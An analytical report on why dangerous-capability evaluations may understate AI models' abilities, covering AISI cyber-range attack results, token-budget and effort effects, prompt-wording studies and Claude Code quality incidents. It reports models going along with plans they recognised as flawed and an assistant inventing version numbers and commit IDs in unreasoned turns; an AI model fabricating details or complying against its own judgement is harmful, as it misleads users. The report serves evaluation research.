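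Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the 32-step attack. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Its progress was still rising at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues tested a later version of the model and classed its curve as having levelled off at a high score.

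The shape of some other models' curves is less certain. AISI ran three of the older models 15 times up to 10 million tokens but five times up to 100 million, so any change beyond 10 million could partly reflect which runs continued, not the larger budget. The range was also an easy target, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A larger budget might help less against a network whose defenders have time to notice the attack.

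Weaker models still trail stronger ones when both have a large budget. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that on the same range, with the same 100-million-token limit, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best US models step 28.5. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

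Raising the token budget can change models' scores without changing their rankings. AISI matched each of two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with the closed models that performed most like it on short hacking tasks. The matches stayed the same when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used a larger set of tasks. A low limit may therefore have little effect on comparisons between models but still mislead evaluators about whether any of them has crossed a threshold.

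The newest models can solve a network harder than these ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this network, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). A larger token budget can't raise a model's success rate on a test it already solves in every run.

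### Why newer models gain more

A success curve can rise from one generation to the next because newer models solve new tasks, solve old ones with fewer tokens, or solve old ones more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues measured these three improvements separately. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves on at least two attempts, so that a single lucky success doesn't count. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve the tasks within its reach, and reliability is the share of attempts at those tasks that succeed.

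They fitted a line to each measure against model release date, adjusting for task difficulty. The table shows the fitted change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach | Tokens per solved task | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | +49 points | 75% fewer | +22 points |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | No clear change | +61 points |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 points | 33% fewer | +15 points |
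| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | No clear change | +22 points |
| HealthBench Hard | +10 points | 49% fewer | No clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | 19% fewer | +10 points |

On the hacking tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, larger budgets extended models' reach most on the hardest tasks, which are also the most likely to need a big budget. For 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit evaluator, AISI compared the time a skilled human would need with the fewest tokens any model had needed. That token count is an estimate of the budget required by the most economical model tested, and it grew roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0.

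AISI summarizes this finding in round numbers: a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week-long task billions. That is a steeper increase than in the fitted relationship, under which a one-hour task would take at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. In both cases, a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. This has little effect on older models, which would have failed those tasks anyway, but it makes newer models fail some tasks they could solve with more tokens.

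AISI measures progress by a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14. For models released over the preceding year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. The 14-hour estimate is rough because it appears to extend beyond the tasks that support it. The longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* described it.

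If a newer model needs a quarter of the tokens for the same task, a test with a small budget underestimates its abilities less. On AISI's six longest hacking tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded every time within 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of them. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth in every attempt once AISI removed the limit. The tasks had become too short for the budget to matter much for these two models.

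Newer models gained more from extra tokens on only some benchmarks. Once a model had begun to solve tasks, its gain per tenfold increase in tokens rose clearly with release date on the hacking tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but showed little or no relationship to release date on SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. The claim that tests understate newer models' capabilities more than older models' is well supported for long tasks whose results the model can check, but weakly supported for short questions.

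### Feedback, long attempts and fresh starts

Models gained from answering again even when they weren't told whether they were right, although part of this gain comes from counting a model as successful if any of its answers was right. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the success rate rose by 25.2 points between the first answer and the best when models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, it rose by 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. McFadyen and colleagues found no significant effect of feedback on whether models eventually succeeded at FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench or HealthBench.

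An attacker who is breaking into a computer gets this kind of feedback without extra effort. If he were following advice on a laboratory procedure, he might have to wait weeks for the result of an experiment, and it might not show which step was wrong. In the laboratory case, a test that gives instant feedback could overstate what he would obtain.

*Interaction Scaling* (July 2026), a much smaller experiment, found a stronger effect of feedback. It gave Claude Sonnet 4 up to 20,000 tokens for each of 15 hard programming tasks. At 5,000 tokens, the model solved 73.3% of tasks by reasoning alone, 77.8% when the best of several independent answers was chosen, and 93.3% when it revised its work after feedback. At 20,000 tokens, every version with feedback solved at least 97.8%. At 1,000 tokens, though, choosing the best of several answers solved 80.0%, while revising after feedback solved only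 57.8%. With only 15 tasks, each counts for almost 7 percentage points, but plausibly a model needs enough tokens to act on feedback before feedback can help.

The same total token budget can go to one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues reused their runs to compare one attempt with the full token limit to ten attempts with a tenth of it each, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Using ten short attempts raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. The gain was 6.3 points on Terminal-Bench and 2.8 points on both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

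Splitting a token budget across several attempts helps only if each attempt has enough tokens to finish the task. Ten attempts overtook one at about 219,000 total tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but not until at least 5 million on Terminal-Bench and 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models gained less from multiple attempts, and on FrontierMath the three newest did slightly better with a single long one. An evaluator who tries only one method could miss capability that the other would reveal, so the total number of tokens doesn't fully describe a test's budget.

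The largest gain, from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench, is doubtful. A language model graded those answers, and its scores typically differed from those of two stronger models by 0.24 on a scale that runs to 1. The paper argues that these errors cancel out because the grader was too generous about as often as it was too harsh. Such errors do cancel out in an average, but taking the best of ten answers tends to select those that the grader overrated. If an answer just below the pass mark had a 17% chance of passing by mistake, ten such answers with independent errors would produce at least one pass 84% of the time. Real errors tend to fall on the same questions, which would reduce the inflation but not remove it.

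### Diminishing returns and the price of training compute

When gains grow with the logarithm of the token budget, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the budget, and on some tasks gains slow down even more. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It compared each model's results at different budgets using Elo, the chess rating system, as if each budget were a separate player. On this scale, a model that draws independent answers and keeps the best one gains exactly 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of 10,000 draws beats the best of another 1,000 with odds of ten to one, which correspond to a 400-point difference.

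The systems kept improving as their token budgets grew, but after an early peak, the gain from each tenfold increase declined. If the decline continues, one long attempt, in which a system can learn from its mistakes, will eventually have no advantage over repeated fresh starts. AISI also noted that METR's results suggested continued gains at high budgets might not extend to all software tasks.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) looked for the same slowdown across many models. It compared published scores with the tokens used to get them, averaging the ten best results at each level of token use. The curves flattened for models from every half-year period examined. But different points on a curve can come from different models, so a flat stretch doesn't prove that any one model had stopped improving. The token budget at which scores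 peaked generally grew over time.

Ruiloba Portilla mainly asked how far extra computation at answering time (inference compute) can replace training compute, which governments might want to limit. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match what models with ten times the training compute did with 111,300. He puts the required increase in inference compute at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both values fit an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that 10 to 100 times more inference compute could replace about a tenfold increase in training compute.

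Extra tokens can substitute for training compute only up to a point. In his data, models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget, and the weaker ones eventually stopped gaining. The rate of substitution also depends on the task. He compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times the compute of the other. The larger one gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller one gained more on another benchmark.

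In a dangerous-capability test, a budget gap can therefore be large but still limited. Raising the limit 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, would have roughly the same effect as a tenfold increase in training compute if the rate from science questions applied to hacking, which is only a guess.

### Effort stayed high throughout

The main experiment set reasoning effort to xhigh for the Claude models and high for OpenAI's, and allowed up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call. McFadyen and colleagues chose that allowance because earlier work found that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam peaked there. They varied the total budget for an attempt but not the effort setting or the task wording. In the terms of the worked model, they raised the limit c and let the system choose how much of it to use, so their results are evidence about the budget gap but provide little evidence about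 the allocation gap.

The design would also have corrected some hasty answers, because it invited the model to reconsider after every answer, which a one-answer test would not do. Some of the gain between first and best answers may come from these corrections, but the experiment can't separate their effect from the benefit of having more guesses.

How the attempts ended is more informative. On SWE-Bench Pro, even with feedback, 31.0% of attempts ended because the model kept giving the same wrong answer, and only 0.3% ran out of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the figures were 46.2% and 4.2%. A higher token limit could not have rescued most of these failures, because the models had left much of the existing allowance unused. Success rates can therefore level off as the limit rises because a model stops using more tokens, even though more tokens might still help.

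Fresh starts help a little to tell these apart. They added almost 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam, so the models were able to answer many of the questions they had failed. On SWE-Bench Pro they added less than 3 points, which suggests that most of the remaining tasks were too hard, although a model that misjudged a task the same way every time would produce the same result.

None of the seven benchmarks tests whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Evaluators can test some of the relevant knowledge with short questions, which a model may answer without reaching the token limit.

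## Experiments on how models judge difficulty and respond to wording

For short questions, the allocation gap depends mostly on whether a question looks as hard as the effort it needs. Most experiments on this use math problems, which come sorted by difficulty and have answers that a program can check.

### How a model learns when to think

Leading AI companies publish little about how they train adaptive thinking, but academic groups describe their methods in full. In *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to begin every response with a marker showing whether the model would think first or answer directly.

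In the first stage of training, the model learns to imitate about 600,000 responses with long reasoning and about 600,000 direct answers, all of them correct. This stage does not teach it when to use each.

It learns that in the second stage, through reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to each problem. A right answer earns a reward r of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Training then makes each response more or less likely according to its advantage,

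A = (r − mean reward of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards).

Earlier methods gave short correct answers a higher reward than long ones. This raises the mean reward, so a long correct answer can fall below it, and training then discourages reasoning that worked. Xu and colleagues kept the rewards equal and added a small bonus, δ, to the advantage of correct answers given without thinking. They also gave long responses more weight than the standard method does, and multiplied the weight of the opening marker by ten because thousands of other tokens would otherwise dilute its influence.

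If all eight responses are right, every advantage is zero and only the bonus remains, so the model drifts towards answering directly. When thinking helps, the bonus competes with accuracy. Suppose the model succeeds with probability p when it answers directly and q when it thinks, and the rewards have standard deviation s. Leaving out the other adjustments, skipping pays on average if

q − p < δ × s × p.

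If δ is 0.1, a made-up value, the right-hand side never exceeds about 3 percentage points. Training this way should therefore allow small losses of accuracy, but not large ones, on the kinds of problems used in training.

The table shows results for the model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). MATH-500 has 500 problems of mixed difficulty, and the AIME problems are harder.

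| Version | MATH-500: thinking skipped | MATH-500: right | AIME 2024: thinking skipped | AIME 2024: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always thinks | 0% | 90.6% | 0% | 65.6% |
| Never thinks | 100% | 75.1% | 100% | 25.5% |
| After the first stage only | 45.2% | 86.3% | 42.5% | 50.9% |
| Separate router chooses | 81.8% | 88.2% | 31.2% | 55.3% |
| After both stages | 77.6% | 92.4% | 12.5% | 69.2% |

After the first stage, the model skipped thinking at about the same rate on both sets, and it scored 14.7 points lower on the AIME than the version that always thinks. The router distinguished the sets better but still lost 10.3 points on the AIME, or about three problems in 30. Both losses are allocation gaps, since more thinking would have helped.

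The fully trained model shows no such loss. It beat the version that always thinks, though some of that gain may come from reinforcement learning, which the other version doesn't appear to have had. It was more accurate on the problems where it skipped thinking than on the rest, but that would happen anyway if it skipped the easy ones. Measuring any loss from skipping directly would require rerunning the skipped problems with thinking forced on.

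The label "never thinks" is slightly misleading. Direct answers on the AIME averaged 10,464 tokens, so the model was still working through the problem in its visible answer. A system that replied in one line would probably lose more accuracy.

### Misjudgement in both directions

Even without training of this kind, models usually write more when solving harder problems. In *DyCon*, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,214 tokens on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 13,008 on AIME 2024. But the model can produce this pattern without recognising at the start that a problem is hard, because it can keep going until it has an answer.

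Models do worse when they have to state a problem's difficulty in advance. In *Think How to Think*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models to label problems as easy or hard, and the models often confused school problems with competition problems. After further training, the models used over 70% fewer tokens on easy tasks and 40% fewer on hard ones while keeping their accuracy, which means they had been using more tokens than they needed on both.

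Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DiffAdapt*, looked for signs that models misjudge difficulty by measuring their uncertainty about each next token. They took 300 mathematics problems at each difficulty level and sampled ten solutions to each. Uncertainty was high on easy problems, 22–25% lower on medium ones, and high again on hard ones, although the models got most of the easy problems right. They interpret the high uncertainty on easy problems as overthinking. That is possible, but there are also more ways to phrase the solution to an easy problem, so the models may have been uncertain about the phrasing rather than the answer.

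*DiffAdapt* uses a small classifier to sort questions into easy, normal and hard, and gives the hard ones only half the maximum token limit, on the assumption that the model will probably fail them anyway. This saves money in ordinary use, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation it would cut the model off on the questions that show how far its abilities extend.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably raise scores either. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compared older open reasoning models with the chat models they came from. OpenThinker-32B scored 58.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, against 67.1% for its chat version, despite giving much longer responses. Reasoning also tended to be longer on the items where the reasoning model did worse. But models reason longer on harder items anyway, so this doesn't prove that the length lowered the scores.

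When a model thinks too little, it seems to cut checking first. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) classified 410,991 sentences from 15 models' solutions to 100 mathematics problems. Open reasoning models used 9–12% of their tokens for checking, or roughly 900 to 1,400 tokens per problem. Models that answered without a reasoning stage used 3–5%, or 24 to 91 tokens. Methods for shortening reasoning also tended to remove checks and second looks disproportionately. The problems came from a difficult competition set, so the study doesn't show whether models check even less when a problem looks routine.

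A test writer's own sense of difficulty is a poor guide to which tasks models will find difficult. *Humanity's First Exam* compared people and models across 19 kinds of simple task and found a correlation of −0.64 between their accuracy. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects in pictures, which models did badly.

### The same problem in different surroundings

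The studies so far compare different problems, so they can't isolate the effect of a problem's appearance. A few experiments keep the problem the same and change something around it.

Liu, Li and colleagues wrote the first sentence of the model's response. For easy problems it was "This is a simple question, let's think quickly", and for hard ones it described the problem as difficult and called for thorough thought. This changed the length of the reasoning more than telling the model in the prompt to think quickly if the problem seemed easy. A model's stated impression of a problem may therefore affect how much it thinks. But the added sentences also included an instruction about speed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the impression from that of the instruction.

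*Reasoning Shift* (2026) varied only the context around a problem. Three open models, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B, solved MATH-500 problems with and without other material in the prompt, such as a long irrelevant passage. The amount of reasoning on the same problem differed significantly. Qwen3-32B reasoned more briefly when the passage was present, even though it typically noted that the passage was irrelevant and showed no sign of confusion. An evaluator could therefore accidentally reduce a model's effort by putting a question after a long document. However, shorter reasoning isn't necessarily worse, and the change had nothing to do with how hard the problem looked.

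*Humanity's First Exam* groups its prompts into families of four, which test the same skill with different names, order or layout. When one of the 12 best models made any mistakes in a family, they were usually all on one prompt. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. All 18 models together gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 on that version and 11 on the other three combined. People had checked that all four versions followed the same logic. Changes that look trivial to a person can evidently have a large effect on a model's accuracy, even at its highest tested effort.

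### Everyday questions with a hidden catch

In February 2026, people on social media shared a question about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The question looks trivial but has a catch, so these answers seem to be a good example of models thinking too little.

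The experiments point to a more complicated cause. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with six different prompts, 20 times each:

| Added to the question | Recommended driving | Median response time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 | 4.6 seconds |
| Role of expert adviser | 0 of 20 | 7.6 seconds |
| Role and facts about the user, including where the car was | 6 of 20 | 8.8 seconds |
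| Role and a structure that makes the model state its task | 17 of 20 | 7.9 seconds |
| Role, structure and facts | 19 of 20 | 9.1 seconds |
| All of these plus background documents | 20 of 20 | 8.3 seconds |

With the expert role, the model took about 60% longer to respond but never answered correctly. With the structured prompt, it took only slightly longer and was usually right. In all 17 successes, the model had described its task as getting the car to the car wash. The content of the response seems to have mattered more than its length, although response time is only a rough measure of tokens, and the experiment tested one question on one model.

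The fix also worked far less well inside longer prompts. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in 100 of 100 trials with the structured prompt alone. When that prompt was part of two longer prompts like those used in commercial products, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, raised a problem with scoring. A model that always recommends driving gets the car-wash question right without noticing the catch. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a small edit. In one version the catch applies, and in the other it doesn't, as when someone goes to the car wash to buy a gift card. Their score is

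S = P(cautious choice when the catch applies) − P(cautious choice when it doesn't).

The cautious choice here is the one the catch would require, such as driving. Ten models answered each version seven times. All ten chose it unnecessarily more often than they missed it when it was necessary, so an ordinary accuracy score made every model look better than it was.

Asking four models to think step by step barely changed S, with shifts between −0.013 and +0.009. One of them, DeepSeek R1, already reasons at length, so the instruction may have been redundant for it. Asking GPT-5.4 to first list the conditions for success made it choose the cautious option more often when there was no catch, but hardly changed its answers when there was one.

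The same thing could happen with the date function from the start of this report. Telling the model to check every branch might lead it to report crashes more often in all functions, including sound ones. If every function in the test contained a fault, the extra reports would look like a gain in skill.

Models sometimes notice that a plan won't work and go along with it anyway. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 impossible plans, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, surrounded by distracting numbers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. The set includes only items that had fooled a strong model, so this rate is a poor estimate of performance in everyday use. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but went along with the plan on 44.0% of items, and never raised the problem on another 28.6%.

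Wu and colleagues then retested four models on the cases where the models had noticed the problem but complied anyway. Each model got over 90% of these cases right when the new prompt pointed out the trap or asked about the underlying fact without the plan. The models had the knowledge, but the original wording hadn't elicited it. This is an elicitation gap, but only part of it can be an allocation gap, because a model that notices the problem and continues doesn't obviously need more tokens.

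### Failures that more reasoning cures

Varying the effort setting on simple-looking tasks gives more direct evidence about haste. *Humanity's First Exam* ran its 544 prompts at low effort and at each model's highest tested setting. In this table, "best of four" is the chance that at least one of four attempts is right.

| Model | Thinking tokens, low → highest | One attempt | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
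| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 → 204 | 94.9% → 97.8% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 787 → 9,852 | 96.9% → 96.8% | 97.6% → 97.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29 → 6,616 | 90.9% → 95.6% | 95.6% → 97.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 125 → 2,951 | 91.0% → 93.4% | 93.7% → 95.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 → 6,340 | 79.3% → 91.7% | 86.4% → 94.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra has the best scores here while spending about 200 tokens on an average question, so a little thinking can be enough. At low effort, it lost 2.9 points on a single attempt and nothing over four attempts. Sonnet 5.5 lost 12.4 points on a single attempt, and four attempts at low effort still did worse than one at max effort. The loss from low effort varies too much between models to generalize from one to another.

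The effect of reasoning effort also varies by task. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from high effort to low, its score on mathematical and symbolic tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on visual tasks fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. (To get credit, the model has to answer all four prompts in a family correctly, four times each.) Extra reasoning helps a model carry out a procedure without slips, but it helps much less when the model has misread the picture.

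*Late but Valuable* (2026) found an even larger effect in a test of decision-making. Claude Haiku 5.5 had to choose whether to accept an option, reject it or continue. It made the best final choice in 74 of 1,200 cases with thinking off and in 668 with thinking on. Most of the loss without thinking came from continuing when it should have accepted. An evaluator who tested the model only with thinking off would have concluded that it couldn't do the task.

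More reasoning can also make answers worse when a question has no definite answer. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) instructed models to reason at increasing length. On questions with no definite answer, models recognised this 77.1% of the time with no reasoning, but only 62.1% of the time with the most reasoning. Accuracy on questions that did have an answer stayed close to 82–84%.

Familiar puzzles with one altered condition cause fewer errors than their fame suggests. In *Humanity's First Exam*, about 8% of the models' errors at their highest effort came from solving the well-known version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise. That is under 1% of all their answers, on a benchmark where every prompt had been answered incorrectly by at least one earlier model. Because these errors occurred even at high effort, rewording the question may reduce them more than allowing the model more reasoning.

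### From puzzles to biology and hacking

The experiment closest to a biology test used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to check whether Xu and colleagues' method worked outside mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.5% when it always thought and 35.3% when it never did. The adaptive version skipped thinking on 31.3% of questions and scored 50.4%. So thinking helps on short science questions, but a model that learned when to skip it by training on mathematics didn't lose accuracy when the subject changed. A much larger commercial model may behave differently.

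Unlike the car-wash question, questions in a biology evaluation contain technical terms and often mention dangerous organisms, which may be enough to prompt careful reasoning. A closer parallel is a question about a standard laboratory protocol with one unusual condition, where a model might give the textbook answer without accounting for that condition. If the model gets only one attempt and no feedback, nothing will correct its initial answer.

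In a hacking task, an attack based on a hasty guess usually fails, and the model can try again. But a hasty decision to ignore something produces no error message. If the model skims a configuration file and decides it contains nothing useful, it may never open the file again. Long tasks should therefore reduce the allocation gap but not necessarily remove it, and I expect the largest gaps on short questions that need several steps but look as if they need only one.

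### The missing experiment

No known study has varied how hard dangerous-capability tasks look while keeping the tasks the same. A simple study would give each task an easy-looking and a hard-looking wording, run the model on both at low, default and maximum effort, and record thinking tokens as well as success.

One wording might call the task a quick check and the other a tricky problem, without hints about the method. Both should be about equally long and appear in the same context, since *Reasoning Shift* found that context alone changes the amount of reasoning. Some tasks should contain no fault, so that a general tendency to report faults doesn't count as skill. Using a helpful-only model would keep refusals out of the results, because models might refuse casual and serious requests at different rates.

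If lower effort caused the failures, the easy-looking wording would reduce both token use and success, mostly on the same tasks, and the difference in success would shrink when effort rose. If success fell but token use didn't, the wording would be affecting the answer in some other way. If the model used fewer tokens but succeeded as often, it would just be saving effort.

The number of tasks needed depends on how consistent the results are. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about

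n = 7.85 × (τ² + 2v/k) / d²

tasks, where k is the number of attempts per wording, v is the average variance between attempts at the same task, and τ is the standard deviation of the wording's true effect across tasks. For a difference of 5 points, with assumed values of v = 0.1 and τ = 0.15, this gives:

| Attempts per wording | Tasks needed | Total attempts at one effort setting |
|---|---|---|
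| 1 | about 700 | 1,400 |
| 5 | about 200 | 2,000 |
| 10 | about 130 | 2,700 |

Li, Zhang and colleagues ran 100 scenarios with seven answers each, and their results provide a rough check on these assumptions. The margins of error on their step-by-step prompt imply that detecting a 5-point change would take between about 50 and 350 scenarios, depending on the model. Showing that maximum effort closes a 5-point gap takes roughly twice as many tasks, about 400 with five attempts per wording, because the evaluator has to compare two differences.

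Existing hacking suites are too small to detect small effects of wording. With the 71 capture-the-flag tasks that AISI used and five attempts per wording, an evaluator could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more. Running 2,000 attempts at long tasks, with up to 50 million tokens each, could also use 100 billion tokens. Short biology questions would use far fewer, and they give a model fewer chances to recover from a hasty start.

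## What users and benchmark testers have seen in deployed systems

Companies sometimes change how much effort a product puts into its answers without changing the underlying model. Users then get an unplanned and badly controlled version of the missing experiment. Unhappy users post more than others, someone whose first sessions went unusually well may mistake ordinary failures for a decline, and companies often change several things within a few weeks. In the cases below, though, the companies confirmed much of what users had noticed.

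### GPT-5's first day

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and its router broke for part of that day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X the next day that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. He said OpenAI was adjusting when the router switched models and would make it clearer which model was answering.

Altman gave no figures for how many answers were affected or how much worse they were. Many complaints that week were about the removal of GPT-4o, an older model that some users preferred, so the number of complaints is weak evidence about the router. But anyone who tested GPT-5 through ChatGPT that day probably measured the fast model more often than OpenAI intended.

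Even when the router worked, it gave most people little reasoning. A few days after launch, Altman wrote that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. A tester with a free account would still have measured mostly the fast model.

### Claude Code in early 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had four relevant changes in ten weeks. The table's information on the first comes from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny. Its information on the other three comes from Anthropic's April 2026 *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

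| Dates in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| From 9 February | Opus 4.6 uses adaptive thinking by default |
| 4 March to 7 April | Default effort drops from high to medium |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug deletes Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn, in sessions that have once been idle for over an hour |
| 16 to 20 April | An instruction limits Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in a final response |

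Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on medium, so it restored the higher default on 7 April. It later called the lower default "the wrong tradeoff". According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), users suspected that the company was saving computing power for its Mythos model, which Anthropic denied.

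The best-known complaint was an analysis of Claude Code logs, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), the analysis found that Claude had gone from reading several files before making a change to editing straight away. It also made more mistakes, gave up earlier and needed more help. The analysis linked these changes to a drop of about 67% in the depth of Claude's thinking by late February.

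That drop came before the change in default effort, so the lower default can't have caused it. Cherny pointed to adaptive thinking and to a problem with the data. Claude Code had stopped displaying Claude's reasoning, and the logs on users' computers no longer contained it, so an analyst could find little reasoning in them even if the model had done as much as before. This is a good objection to the 67% figure, but it doesn't explain why Claude read fewer files, which the logs recorded directly.

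In a second comment, Cherny described a problem much closer to an allocation gap. He had read five transcripts from a user whose sessions ran at high effort throughout. In some turns, Claude had made up a version number for the payment service Stripe, part of a commit ID and a list of software packages. Those turns contained no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny believed that adaptive thinking had allocated too little reasoning to the turns with errors. Claude needed to look up all three details, but they are small and can seem like quick recall, which fits the idea that the system misjudged them as easy.

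This is the only incident here that suggests misjudged difficulty at a high effort setting, and the evidence is five transcripts that a user chose because they went wrong. Turns with no reasoning may also differ from other turns in ways that make mistakes more likely. Cherny suggested switching off adaptive thinking, which gives the model a fixed reasoning budget. One user replied that this made a huge difference, and another said the results were just as poor. Anthropic later blamed the complaints on the lower default, the bug and the word limits, and didn't mention adaptive thinking.

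Choosing the highest effort setting didn't protect users from the other problems. In April, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, complained that Claude Code was sloppy and repeated its mistakes even at max effort, during two weeks that overlapped with the bug. The bug removed reasoning the model had already done, and a higher effort setting wouldn't restore it.

Neither Anthropic's staff's use of Claude Code nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems users reported. The word limits passed several weeks of internal testing before one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop. A standard test suite can evidently miss a loss that matters to people with hard tasks. But a 3% drop is small, and users who called the tool unusable may have been describing several faults at once.

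None of the three changes Anthropic blamed affected its API. In March, Opus 4.6 would have run at medium effort by default for a tester using Claude Code, but at high effort for one who chose that setting through the API.

### How much the effort setting changed Fable's scores

Anthropic didn't publish scores for medium and high effort in Claude Code, but its safety report for a later model, Claude Fable 5 (released in June 2026), gives an idea of how much the setting can matter. Fable's pass rate on the Diamond subset of FrontierCode, a set of 150 programming tasks taken from real open-source projects, reportedly rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at max. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows the curve as a graph and prints only the pass rate at xhigh, 30.2%, which fits the upper figure. The lower figure is also plausible, since the card says that Fable beat every other model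 from medium effort upward, and the best rival result it prints is 14.5%. The website Digital Applied (2026) concludes that effort is "a real lever on hard tasks".

If the reported figures are right, a tester who ran Fable at low effort would have seen less than two fifths of what it could do at max effort. This difference comes from the effort setting, which a tester can raise. It doesn't show how often Fable misjudges a task when the setting is already high.

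Other tests in the same card show much smaller effects. On the six proofs of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable without some of its safeguards, scored 98.3% at low effort and 99.8% at medium, high and xhigh. The low-effort score left almost no room for improvement. Even at low effort, the model used about 42,000 tokens per attempt, so it still worked on the problems at length. On Vending-Bench, Fable did best at high effort, not at max.

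### One model, two products

At low effort, the requested model still answers, but with Fable 5 a different model sometimes answers instead. Anthropic released the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners and as Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 came with classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of leading AI models, or distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice. Through the API, the classifier blocked flagged requests unless the programmer had set up a fallback.

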